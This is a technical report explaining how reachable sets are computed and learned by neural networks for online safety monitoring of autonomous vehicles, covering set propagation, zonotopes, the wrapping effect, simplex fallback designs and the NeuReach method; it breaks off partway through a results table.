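# Neural networks that predict reachable sets for online safety monitoring of autonomous vehicles

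## What a safety monitor asks and how a reachable set answers

Online safety monitoring checks an autonomous vehicle's decisions while it drives. The vehicle's main software chooses how to steer and brake, and it often contains complex parts such as machine learning, as *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes. A safety monitor is a separate program. Many times a second, it receives an estimate of where the vehicle and its surroundings are, along with the main software's proposed control, and reports whether a collision is possible within a short horizon, often a second or a few seconds. It can do this by computing a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given moment, given the uncertainty about its present state and future inputs. Computing such sets can take longer than the monitor has, so researchers have trained neural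 networks to predict them. The networks are fast but inexact, and much of the research concerns what guarantee remains when a predicted set replaces a computed one.

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the monitor's task as a function that returns either "safe" or "unsafe". The function's inputs are a time step and a number of steps, the present states of the ego vehicle (the one whose safety is being checked) and the vehicles around it, the planned control, the equations of motion, and two safety rules. The first rule is that each vehicle must stay within fixed limits, such as the edges of the road. The second is that the area the ego vehicle occupies must not overlap the area occupied by any other vehicle.

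Pek and Althoff (2020) complained that online verification was still too slow for planners that replan at least 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per cycle. A car at 10 m/s covers half a metre in that time. *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Althoff and Dolan) proposed a looser limit: when a pedestrian steps into the road, the check should finish within about 0.3 seconds, before a human driver would react. Some methods without a neural network already meet the 50-millisecond limit. The framework in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) needed 14 to 16 milliseconds in two test scenarios.

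### Why a few trajectories do not settle the matter

The state x of a vehicle is a list of numbers that describes it at one instant, including at least its position, heading and speed. The input u is everything that acts on the vehicle, such as steering, acceleration and disturbances. A model of the vehicle is a function f that gives the rate of change of the state, x′ = f(x, u). This equation yields one trajectory for an exact starting state and an exact history of inputs. A program can check that trajectory against the obstacles almost instantly.

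Sensors locate a car only to within some tolerance, and nobody knows what the driver in the next lane will do. Monitors usually handle this with bounded uncertainty, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each unknown quantity without assuming which values in between are more likely. Althoff and Dolan set the limits for sensor noise at four standard deviations on either side, which covers 99.994 per cent of values if the noise is Gaussian. Any guarantee excludes values outside the chosen limits.

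Many planners test their intended path against the most likely motion of each surrounding vehicle. Pek and colleagues object that the path is then safe only as long as the others move as predicted. In their highway scenario, the planner assumes that every other car keeps its speed, but a car in the neighbouring lane may cut in.

Althoff and Dolan point out that the number of simulations needed typically grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables, so running more of them has limited benefit. The vehicle model of Fan and colleagues has six state variables and two controls. Trying only a low, a middle and a high value of each takes 3⁸, or 6,561, runs for one vehicle, even if the controls stay constant during each run. The cases between the sampled values would still be unchecked.

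A reachable set covers them all at once. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, give the standard definition. Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states and U the set of allowed input values. The reachable set at time t is then

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, x′ = f(x, u), and u(s) ∈ U for every s from 0 to t }.

The reachable set R(t) contains the state at time t of every trajectory that starts in X₀ and has an input that stays within U. The input may vary freely within U over time. The reachable tube over the interval from 0 to T is the union of the sets R(t) for all t in that interval.

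For most systems of interest, nobody can compute R(t) exactly. Althoff and colleagues state that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. In practice one computes an over-approximation, a set that contains all of R(t) and possibly more. If the over-approximation stays clear of every obstacle, so does R(t), and the vehicle is safe under the model. If it touches an obstacle, the check is inconclusive, because the contact may lie outside R(t). A method is sound if its output is always an over-approximation, so under the model it never classifies an unsafe vehicle as safe.

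### A car on a straight road

Suppose a car is travelling at exactly 10 m/s and its acceleration can be anywhere between −8 and +3 m/s². (Pek and colleagues also used 8 m/s² as the limit for vehicles.) In one second, the car travels 10 − 4 = 6 m under full braking and 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 m under full acceleration. It can also travel any distance in between, so the reachable positions of its centre after one second run from 6 to 11.5 m ahead of where it started.

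If the sensors give the starting position only to within half a metre either way, the range becomes 5.5 to 12 m. A car 4.5 m long extends 2.25 m in front of and behind its centre, so the stretch of road it might occupy runs from 3.25 to 14.25 m. A stationary lorry whose rear is 14.5 m away is clear of that stretch by 25 cm. If the speed is also uncertain by half a metre per second either way, the stretch grows to between 2.75 and 14.75 m. The lorry's rear is now inside it, so the monitor can no longer rule out a collision.

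Checking only the final moment can miss a collision. With the speed known exactly, the stretch for t = 1 begins at 3.25 m, so it excludes a traffic cone 3 m ahead of the car's centre that the car has already driven over, but the reachable tube contains the cone. For a moving obstacle, the monitor has to compare the two occupied areas moment by moment, because two vehicles can safely use the same piece of road at different times.

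The example also shows that simulation can miss reachable states and over-approximation can include unreachable ones. Suppose the car starts from an exactly known position and ends the second at 7.5 m/s. With constant acceleration, it travels 8.75 m. If it accelerates fully for half a second and then brakes fully, it travels 10.13 m. If it brakes first, it travels 7.38 m. No set of constant-acceleration runs, however dense, would find these last two states. In a plane with position on one axis and speed on the other, the reachable set is a slanted lens. The simplest enclosure is a box, with positions from 6 to 11.5 m and speeds from 2 to 13 m/s. The box is a valid over-approximation, but the lens fills only a third of it. The rest consists of impossible combinations, such as a car that has covered just 6 m and is moving at 13 m/s.

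The size of the set depends mostly on U and on the horizon. The wide range of accelerations suits a vehicle whose intentions are unknown. The ego vehicle's plan is available, so Fan and colleagues allow it only a narrow band around the planned control, while they give other vehicles the full range. After one second, an ego car that plans to hold its speed and keeps its acceleration within ±0.2 m/s² is between 9.9 and 10.1 m ahead, a strip 20 cm long. Over two seconds, the car of unknown intentions may have stopped after 6.25 m or travelled 26 m. The uncertainty in its position has grown from 5.5 m at one second to almost 20 m, which is why Pek and colleagues warn that over long horizons such sets may block the whole road.

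### The bicycle model

Real cars steer, and the usual model for that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, give its simplest, kinematic form:

```
x′ = v cos(ψ + β)
y′ = v sin(ψ + β)
ψ′ = (v / l_r) sin β
v′ = a
β  = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) · tan δ )
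```

The state consists of the coordinates x and y of the car's centre of mass on the road, the heading ψ and the speed v (x no longer denotes the whole state). The two inputs are the acceleration a and the steering angle δ of the front wheel. The lengths l_f and l_r run from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves. For the sedan that Kong and colleagues drove, l_f was 1.105 m and l_r was 1.738 m. At 10 m/s, a steering angle of five degrees turns such a car by about 18 degrees in one second and moves it about 2 m sideways.

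Because of the sines and cosines, two sums are no longer enough to compute the reachable set, as they were on the straight road. The standard method is set propagation, which advances a set in short time steps.

The kinematic model is also only approximate. Kong and colleagues drove a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s and compared measured positions with the model's forecasts. With a calculation step of 100 milliseconds, the mean error was 8 cm after 0.2 seconds and 40 cm after 0.8 seconds. A dynamic bicycle model, which includes tyre forces, reduced the error at 0.8 seconds to 27 cm. A reachable set that is sound for the kinematic equations may therefore fail to contain the real car unless U also includes a disturbance large enough to cover such errors. Accordingly, Althoff and Dolan's *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014) guarantees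 safety only "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors".

### Two kinds of error and a second controller

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It misses a collision if it reports "safe" when some allowed behaviour ends in a crash, and it raises a false alarm if it reports danger when no allowed behaviour ends in one. Soundness rules out missed collisions under the model but does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that always reported danger would be sound. False alarms occur because an over-approximation can include states the car cannot reach. For example, a car in a bend can reach a curved strip of road, but a box around that strip also covers ground inside the bend, where another car may be parked. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, count very coarse over-approximations, which cause many false alarms,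 among the main obstacles to practical use.

It would be wrong to think of the false alarm as the harmless error. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, describe a car that is close to a collision but still has room to avoid it. If its software wrongly judges the collision unavoidable, it will prepare for the impact when it ought to swerve. (Some methods address avoidability directly, with a value function whose sign marks the states from which no escape remains.)

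The response to an alarm depends on the rest of the system, which is usually a simplex architecture. Lui Sha published this design in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance and a high-assurance subsystem. The high-performance controller, which may be an unverified neural network, drives as long as the monitor classifies its commands as safe. Otherwise, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over. The fallback only has to keep or restore safety, not drive well, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), versions for driving check before execution whether a collision threatens and whether a fallback is feasible.

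That second check matters because an alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to help. Pek and colleagues therefore verify a trajectory that joins the first part of the planned motion to a fail-safe manoeuvre. If this trajectory passes, the car may begin the planned part. The procedure repeats in the next cycle, and if no new trajectory passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already verified. The car therefore always has a verified manoeuvre to fall back on, even if the computer running the check fails, because the last one is stored in redundant memory.

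The simulations of Fan and colleagues use a weaker arrangement, in which the car brakes at 3 m/s² after an "unsafe" verdict. Their cars start at up to about 8 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 2.7 seconds and 10.7 m, but the check covers only the next second. A "safe" verdict therefore does not show whether the car could still stop in time if it began braking at the end of that second.

### Three problems with similar names

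The literature uses much the same terms for three separate problems that involve both neural networks and reachability. This report covers the one in which a network takes a description of the initial set, and possibly of the inputs and the time, and returns a reachable set of the vehicle. The vehicle's controller may be of any kind.

Neural network verification examines which outputs a trained network can produce from a given set of inputs, and whether all of them satisfy some requirement. It need not involve a vehicle, and it does not follow a system over time. An annual competition compares verification tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams.

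When a neural network steers a vehicle, the reachable set must be computed for the vehicle and the network together. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate field, which includes network verification as a step but places the requirement on the vehicle's states rather than the network's outputs. The procedure in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) first computes a set containing every command the network could issue at a sampling instant. It holds that set fixed until the next instant while an ordinary reachability tool moves the vehicle's states forward, and it returns either "safe" or "uncertain". In the control benchmarks of *Closing the Loop* (2026), most of the approximation error that mattered came from the equations of the controlled machine, so the network is not always the hard part to analyze.

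The problems are connected. Fan and colleagues generated their training examples with NNV (neural network verification), a tool that also handles systems controlled by neural networks. They used it to compute how sets of vehicle states evolve, then trained a different kind of network to reproduce the results. That network does not inherit NNV's guarantees. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that its sets may not completely cover the computed ones, and that a safety verdict may then, with small probability, be wrong.

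## Computing reachable sets one step at a time

An ordinary simulator takes one starting state, advances it by a short time step and repeats. Set propagation does the same with the whole starting set X₀. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that such methods can handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear systems with only tens.

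A linear system obeys x′ = Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. Without an input, multiplying any state by the matrix e^(AΔ) gives the state a time Δ later, so the same matrix can advance a whole set. For a short step, this matrix is close to I + AΔ, where I is the identity matrix. The bicycle model contains sines and cosines, so no single matrix is exact for every state in a set. The usual remedy is to use an approximate matrix and enlarge the resulting set by a margin that covers the error.

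### One cycle for a car

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, worked out this remedy, and Althoff and Dolan later used a version of it on a Cadillac SRX. Suppose the algorithm already has a set R(t) that contains every possible state at time t. It picks a point c near the centre of the set and replaces the function f by its tangent there:

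x′ ∈ f(c, u₀) + A(x − c) + B(u − u₀) + L

Here u₀ is the centre of the input set U, and A and B are the matrices of derivatives of f with respect to the state and the input. L is a box that contains the difference between f and its linear approximation for every state and input possible during the step. Including L makes the linear system's reachable set contain the nonlinear system's, though it is slightly larger.

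The algorithm then maps the set with the matrix, adds what the inputs and the linearisation error can contribute, and simplifies the result:

R(t + Δ) = reduce( e^(AΔ) R(t) ⊕ D ⊕ E )

The sign ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other. D contains the motion of the centre and everything the uncertain inputs can add during one step, and E contains everything the error in L can add. The function "reduce" returns a simpler set that contains the one it received. The next cycle starts from the new set.

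The size of L comes from a bound on the gap between a function and its tangent. For each ordered pair of variables, the bound includes half the largest second derivative times the product of the two variables' distances from the point of contact. Suppose a car's speed stays between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s during the step and its heading stays within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of the road's direction. If the slip angle β is ignored, its sideways velocity is v sin ψ, and the tangent at 10 m/s and zero heading is 10ψ. The second derivative that mixes speed and heading is at most 1, and the one for heading alone is at most 1.05. The bound is therefore ½ × (2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1² × 1.05), or 0.055 m/s, which is only slightly too large, since the largest actual error is 0.052 m/s. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, it moves each side of the set outwards by about 5.5 mm. Wide sets grow faster than narrow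 ones, because doubling the uncertainty in speed and heading raises the bound to 0.24 m/s, more than four times as much.

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss prove that their bound is smallest when the tangent touches f at the centre of the states covered during the step. Their algorithm needs this centre before it has computed those states, so it estimates the centre by advancing the current one half a step. The algorithm in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) instead lets the entries of A and B range over sets wide enough to cover the nonlinear behaviour, so it needs no separate box L for the error.

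R(t) and R(t + Δ) describe only two instants. To cover the time between them, Althoff and Dolan take the convex hull of the two sets, the smallest convex set that contains both. They enlarge it to allow for trajectories that curve and inputs that vary between the two instants. To compute the strip of road the car may occupy, they enclose the possible positions from this set in a rectangle aligned with the planned direction, then widen and lengthen it to account for the car's dimensions and uncertain heading.

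### Why the steps must run in order

The box L has to cover all states possible during the step, but those states depend on L. Althoff and Dolan therefore start with a guess for L, which is the error box of the previous step enlarged by a factor of 1.8. They compute the new set using this guess, then check that the error over the new set fits inside the guessed box. If it does not, the verification stops and the monitor treats the manoeuvre as unsafe.

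Althoff, Stursberg and Buss had instead split the set in two whenever the error exceeded a fixed limit. Each half has a smaller error because it is smaller, but the algorithm must propagate both halves and may have to split them again. Althoff and Dolan rejected splitting because it makes the computing time unpredictable, and their planner requires the time of each result to be known in advance.

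The algorithm needs the previous set to find L, whichever method it uses. It cannot bound the error of step 40, or map the set through that step, until step 39 has finished. Althoff and Dolan used steps of 0.01 seconds, so computing the sets for one second of driving takes 100 sequential steps, and adding processors does not reduce that number.

Parallel computation can still shorten each cycle. Before propagating any sets, Althoff and Dolan simulate a single trajectory from the centre of the starting set, with noise and disturbances held at their middle values. They then linearise the equations around each point of that trajectory and compute the matrices e^(AΔ), handling all the points in parallel. The occupied strips of road can also be computed in parallel once the sets they depend on are available. The error guess, the mapping of the set, the check and the simplification must still be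 done one time step at a time. A learned reachability function that takes time as an input can return the set for one second ahead without first computing the 99 sets before it.

### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

How much a cycle costs, and how much it exaggerates, depends on how the computer stores the set. A box needs only two numbers per variable, but it cannot express that one variable depends on another. A zonotope can. It consists of a centre c and generators g₁, …, g_h, and contains the points

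c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h, where each coefficient β_i lies between −1 and 1.

A box is the special case with one generator along each axis. If G is the matrix whose columns are the generators, ⟨c, G⟩ describes the zonotope, and the two operations that the cycle needs are short. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, give them as

M⟨c, G⟩ = ⟨Mc, MG⟩

⟨c₁, G₁⟩ ⊕ ⟨c₂, G₂⟩ = ⟨c₁ + c₂, [G₁ G₂]⟩

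Applying a linear map to a zonotope multiplies its centre and every generator by the map's matrix. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Both results are exact. The smallest axis-aligned box around a zonotope is also easy to compute, since its half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries for that axis.

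In the earlier example, a car is on a straight road, with its position known to within 0.5 m and its speed, about 10 m/s, to within 0.5 m/s. The generators are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), with position written first. After one second at constant speed, the centre has moved 10 m. The first generator is unchanged, but the second has become (0.5, 0.5), which is slanted because a faster car is also further ahead. If the acceleration can vary within ±2 m/s², it can change the position by up to 1 m and the speed by up to 2 m/s during that second. A box around these changes adds the generators (1, 0) and (0, 2), making four in total. The smallest box around the resulting set extends 2 m either way in position and 2.5 m/s either way in speed.

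A star set can represent a set with one corner cut off, which a zonotope cannot do because it is always symmetric about its centre. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a star set by a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m and a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d. The set contains the points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m whose coefficients satisfy all the constraints. If the constraints say only that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope. A linear map changes the centre and the basis vectors but not the constraints, and cutting the set with a plane adds one constraint.

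Suppose a measurement shows that the car in the example, before acceleration is included, is no more than 10.5 m along the road. Its position is 10 + 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂, so the new constraint is α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. Adding up absolute values would still give an upper limit of 11 m, because that sum ignores the constraint. Finding the true limit requires maximising the position over all permitted coefficients. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. Each variable requires two linear programs, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, so a vehicle with six variables requires twelve. Checking whether a star set is empty, for instance after intersecting it with an unsafe region, also requires a linear program.

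| | Box | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | must be boxed again | exact | exact |
| Minkowski sum | exact | exact, adds generators | exact, adds vectors and constraints |
| Cut by a plane | must be enclosed again | must be enclosed again | exact, adds a constraint |
| Limits of a variable | stored | sum of absolute values | two linear programs |

Tran and colleagues chose star sets for analysing neural networks, where a common operation replaces negative numbers with zero, which cuts a set along a plane. They built the method into NNV, a tool that Fan and colleagues later used to get their training examples.

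### Too many generators

The Minkowski sums add generators to the list at every step. For a vehicle with six state variables, the error box alone can add six, so after a hundred steps the list may hold more than 600. The algorithm multiplies all of them by a matrix at each step, so memory and computing time grow with the square of the number of steps, as Althoff and colleagues note. If the algorithm caps the list after every step, memory and computing time grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but each reduction makes the set larger. Researchers state the cap as an order, the number of generators divided by the number of state variables. Althoff and Dolan used an order of 200, which allows 1,400 generators for their seven variables.

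Krsmanović and colleagues distinguish two ways to shorten the list of generators. Boxing keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box. For example, the generators (0.3, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.2) span a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees, with an area of 0.48. The smallest upright box around it has the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) and an area of 1. This example replaces two generators with two, so the list gets no shorter, but a box in two dimensions has only two generators even when it replaces fifty.

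Absorption removes some generators and lengthens some of the remaining ones to cover them. For example, suppose we remove (0, 0.1) and keep (1, 0) and (1, 1). Since (0, 0.1) = 0.1 × (1, 1) − 0.1 × (1, 0), it is enough to lengthen both remaining generators by 10 per cent. Absorption works well when the remaining generators are at right angles to each other and less well when they are nearly parallel, because a short vector may then be the difference of two long ones.

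Most tools use one reduction method throughout. *RAZeR* chooses for each generator separately, by looking ahead to the matrix M of the next step. Its estimate of what boxing a generator g will cost is

W(M, g) = ‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖ M g ‖₁

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. This is the difference between the extent of the box after the next step and the extent the generator itself would have had. For a rotation by ten degrees, boxing the generator (1, 0) costs nothing, while boxing the diagonal (1, 1) costs 0.35. A similar formula estimates the cost of absorption, and the algorithm takes the cheaper option. The result contains the original zonotope whatever the estimates, so a poor estimate makes the set larger without making it unsound.

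On eleven nonlinear test scenarios, this gave smaller final sets than the fixed methods in almost every case, but took about 10 per cent more computing time on average than the best fixed method. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, ROBE and JET, which Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to inaccurate predictions of the next matrix. Some runs with a fixed method never finished because the set grew out of control, so the choice of reduction can determine whether the computation produces a usable set.

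### The wrapping effect

Repeated simplification adds error that compounds, as a rotating square shows. Suppose a square of half-width 1 is centred on the origin with its sides parallel to the axes. If we rotate it by ten degrees and enclose it in the smallest upright box, the box has a half-width of cos 10° + sin 10°, or 1.16. If we rotate that box by another ten degrees and enclose it again, the half-width grows to 1.34, because the second box must also contain the corners that the first box added, which the original square never reached. After the third, fourth and fifth rotations, the half-width is 1.55, 1.80 and 2.09.

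If the original square turns by 50 degrees and the program boxes it only once, the box's half-width is cos 50° + sin 50°, or 1.41. The motion is the same in both cases and the true set is still a square with an area of 4, but the final box has an area of 7.9 with one boxing and 17.4 with five. The extra growth from boxing each previous box is called the wrapping effect.

Shorter steps make the overestimate worse. Rotating the set fifty times by one degree, and boxing it after each rotation, gives a half-width of 2.36, which approaches 2.39 as the steps shrink. Shorter steps make an ordinary simulation more accurate, but Althoff and colleagues point out that this is generally no longer true when the algorithm simplifies the set after every step.

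The box overestimates much more over longer turns, because the growth factors from each step multiply. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* gives the example of repeated rotation by 45 degrees, where the box grows by a factor of √2 each time. After eight rotations, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. With steps of ten degrees, a full circle produces a box about 199 times as wide.

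A turning car produces this rotation if the monitor records positions relative to the car, as metres ahead and metres to the left. A parked van then appears to swing around the car as it turns. The sedan described earlier, at 10 m/s with its front wheels at five degrees, takes almost three seconds to turn by 50 degrees. If the van's position is initially known to within 1 m in each direction and the monitor encloses the result in a box every 0.01 seconds, the computed uncertainty grows to 2.39 m in each direction over that turn, although the actual uncertainty stays the same.

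In coordinates fixed to the road, an error in the car's position does not rotate, but other errors still interact in ways that a box cannot represent. A car to the left of its planned path steers right, and one to the right steers left. A box over offset and heading also includes states in which the car is left of the path and heading further left. The car cannot reach these states, but the algorithm still has to carry them forward into the next step.

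Zonotopes avoid most of the wrapping effect, because rotating a zonotope only rotates its generators. The square in the example would go through all five rotations without growing, and a single box drawn around it at the end would have a half-width of 1.41. The effect returns only when the algorithm reduces the number of generators, which is why Althoff and Dolan keep so many.

Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid the effect entirely for a linear system whose matrix never changes. It moves the starting set and the contribution of the inputs forward separately, and adds the contributions to a running total that no later step multiplies by the matrix. The sets that are multiplied by the matrix never gain generators. The method relies on superposition, the rule that in a linear system the effects of the starting state and of the inputs add up. Superposition does not hold for a car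 with nonlinear dynamics, because the linearisation error in each step depends on the whole set.

A zonotope is convex however many generators it has, but the possible positions of a car in a bend may form a curved band. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, warn that convex enclosures can hide such features and that the resulting overestimate accumulates over time. Polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients may multiply one another, can follow a curve, but they require more computation. Althoff and colleagues calculate that the number of operations needed to apply a quadratic function to one grows with the fourth power of the number of variables.

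### The cost of a grid

The other classical method computes a value function instead of moving a set. It does this by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of points that covers the state space. The sign of the function at a state indicates whether that state belongs to the reachable set. This method handles strongly nonlinear motion and sets of any shape well, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of variables. With 50 points along each axis, a model with three variables, such as two coordinates and a heading, needs 50³, or 125,000 points. A model with six variables, like that of Fan and colleagues, needs 50⁶, or 15.6 billion. At four bytes per value, the first grid fills half a megabyte and the second 62.5 gigabytes, and the solver has to update every point at every time step. The seventh variable in Althoff and Dolan's model would multiply the second grid's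 point count and memory by 50.

Set propagation scales far better than a grid. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss tested their method on a chain of water tanks with one state variable per tank, and the computing time rose by a factor of 39 when they went from 6 tanks to 30. A grid with 50 points per axis would have grown by a factor of 50²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁴⁰. Set propagation therefore better suits a monitor that has to start over in each new traffic situation, and a grid is practical mainly for small models or for work done before the drive.

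### What soundness rests on

Set propagation takes a lot of computation, but it proves that the car's state stays within the computed sets. If R(t) contains every state the car can be in at time t, then R(t + Δ) contains every state it can be in one step later, because the map is exact and the additions and the reduction can only enlarge the set. The starting set contains the car's state by assumption, so every later set does too, for any number of steps.

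According to Althoff and Dolan, the proof requires sensors that detect every relevant road user, models that allow every behaviour that could matter, and wide enough limits on noise and disturbances. It also assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules until the monitor detects a violation.

The test drives met some of these conditions only roughly. Althoff and Dolan set the limits for errors in position and heading at three standard deviations, which leaves out about one reading in 370 if the noise is Gaussian. They allowed for disturbances in only two of the seven equations, those for the slip angle and the yaw rate (the speed at which the car turns), and set the disturbances in the other five to zero. They left finding limits supported by extensive driving to later work, and proposed estimating disturbances on the road and widening the limits whenever a disturbance fell outside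 them.

Zhang and colleagues object more generally that accurate models of complex systems are often unavailable or hard to obtain. Their method doesn't need a known model. Instead, it collects every model of a given form that is consistent with measured data and a bound on the noise, then propagates the set through all of them at once. The guarantee remains, but it now depends on the noise bound and the assumed form of the equations (linear or polynomial).

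The assumption about traffic rules can fail during a drive. In one of Althoff and Dolan's scenarios, with simulated traffic around the real car, the monitor has approved a manoeuvre around an obstacle. After 5.9 seconds, it detects that an oncoming vehicle has left its lane. It drops the assumption that this vehicle will keep to its lane, so the area the vehicle might occupy spreads across the road. The manoeuvre is no longer safe, so the car plans to brake instead, and the monitor verifies that the car will stop before the other vehicle could reach it.

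## Learning reachable sets from simulated trajectories

Set propagation must be rerun whenever the starting set X₀ changes, and a monitor receives a new X₀ in every cycle. Because the vehicle's equations of motion hardly change between cycles, a network R can be trained once and reused for each new X₀. This network, called a learned reachability function, takes a description of X₀ and a time t and returns a set R(X₀, t) that should contain the reachable set at that time. Training requires heavy computation, but each new starting set then requires only one pass through the network.

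Computer scientists call this amortisation, because it spreads a one-off computation over many uses. If training takes five minutes and a monitor makes 20 queries a second for each of ten vehicles, it makes 720,000 queries in an hour, so training adds about 0.4 milliseconds per query. For a monitor, the total computing time matters less than when the computing happens, and training happens before the drive, when no real-time answers are needed. The saving depends on the queries resembling the training examples. If the car is heavily loaded or the road is wet, a classical algorithm needs only new numbers in its equations, but a network must be retrained unless those numbers were already among its inputs.

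*NeuReach* (Sun and Mitra, 2022) states the idea most clearly. Later designs have changed several parts of the tool, but it is simple enough to explain in full. It needs only a simulator, not the system's equations. The simulator must return the state ξ(x₀, t) reached from a starting state x₀ at any time t up to some limit.

### How NeuReach learns a set

A network takes in and returns lists of numbers, so both sets need a short description. The user picks a family of starting sets, such as balls, which a centre and a radius describe completely. NeuReach returns an ellipsoid, the set of all points x for which

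‖C (x − c)‖ ≤ 1

where c is the centre, C is a square matrix that fixes the shape, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The network supplies only C. To find the centre, NeuReach simulates one trajectory from the average starting state and takes the state it reaches at time t.

In the earlier example, the car drives on a straight road at a constant speed that the monitor knows only roughly. Let X₀ be a disc of radius 0.5 in the plane of position (in metres) and speed (in metres per second). After t seconds, the disc has become a slanted ellipse. A point is in this ellipse exactly when the matrix with rows (2, −2t) and (0, 2) maps its offset from the centre to a vector of length at most 1. For example, a car that started 0.3 m ahead of the average and 0.4 m/s faster is 0.7 m ahead after one second. For t = 1, the matrix maps (0.7, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the car is on the edge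 of the ellipse. A network would have to learn this matrix from examples, for every radius and every t.

By default, NeuReach draws 100 starting sets at random, then ten starting states from each set, and simulates a trajectory from every state. It then picks 100 random moments on each trajectory, which gives 100,000 training samples from 1,000 trajectories. Ten points cannot outline a set with six uncertain variables, so the method relies on similar starting sets having similar reachable sets, which lets the network pool the points from many of them.

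For each sample, let g be the length ‖C(x − c)‖ for the simulated state x. The state lies inside the predicted ellipsoid if g is at most 1. The obvious goal would be to minimise the share of samples with g above 1, but that share changes in jumps as the network's weights change, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. NeuReach uses a hinge loss instead:

max(0, (g − 1)/α + 1), with α = 0.001 by default.

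This loss is zero up to g = 0.999, reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid and continues to rise linearly outside it, reaching 11 for a state 1 per cent beyond the edge.

With this loss alone, the network could contain every state by predicting enormous ellipsoids. Sun and Mitra therefore add a penalty of −log det(CᵀC), where det stands for the determinant. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/|det C|, so the penalty equals twice the logarithm of the volume, plus a constant. Training minimises

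(mean hinge loss) + λ × (mean penalty), with λ = 0.03 by default.

The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes volume relative to missed states. Halving the volume of every ellipsoid lowers the second term by 0.042, so it reduces the total loss only if it raises the mean hinge loss by less than that. The settings also limit how many training states can remain outside the ellipsoids once training has fully converged. At the minimum, enlarging every ellipsoid by the same small factor cannot reduce the loss. For ellipsoids in n variables, this means that the share of training states outside is at most 2nλα. (Sun and Mitra do not give this formula, but it follows from their loss.) With the default settings and two variables, the limit is 0.00012, or 12 of the 100,000 samples. Raising λ should therefore increase the misses, and when Sun and Mitra raised it for a jet-engine model, the sets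 did become smaller and the errors more frequent.

Because the network takes time as an input, it does not propagate sets from one step to the next. This avoids the wrapping effect and a growing list of generators. The central trajectory still advances step by step, but each step produces a single state rather than a set, and one run gives the centres of the sets at all times.

### Four test systems, none of them a car

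Sun and Mitra tested NeuReach on two standard two-variable models (the Van der Pol oscillator and a jet engine) and on models of a quadrotor drone and an F-16 fighter. The quadrotor model has eight variables and a neural network controller. The F-16 model has 16 variables and includes an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. They predicted only the three position coordinates for the quadrotor and only airspeed and altitude for the F-16.

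Sun and Mitra compared NeuReach with DryVR, which Fan, Qi and colleagues developed in *DRYVR* (2017) with automotive systems such as emergency braking and lane merging in mind. Like NeuReach, DryVR surrounds a central trajectory, but it uses a ball. The ball's radius at each time comes from a function, learned from simulations, that limits how far apart two trajectories can drift. DryVR normally learns this function anew for each starting set, but for a fair comparison, Sun and Mitra fitted it once, on NeuReach's training data, and reused it.

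The test used ten new starting sets per system and 100 trajectories from each set. In the results below, the volume is the total over all time steps, averaged over the ten starting sets. The error is the share of simulated states outside the predicted set.

| System | NeuReach volume | NeuReach error | DryVR volume | DryVR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 17.9 | 0.001 | 38.3 | 0.003 |
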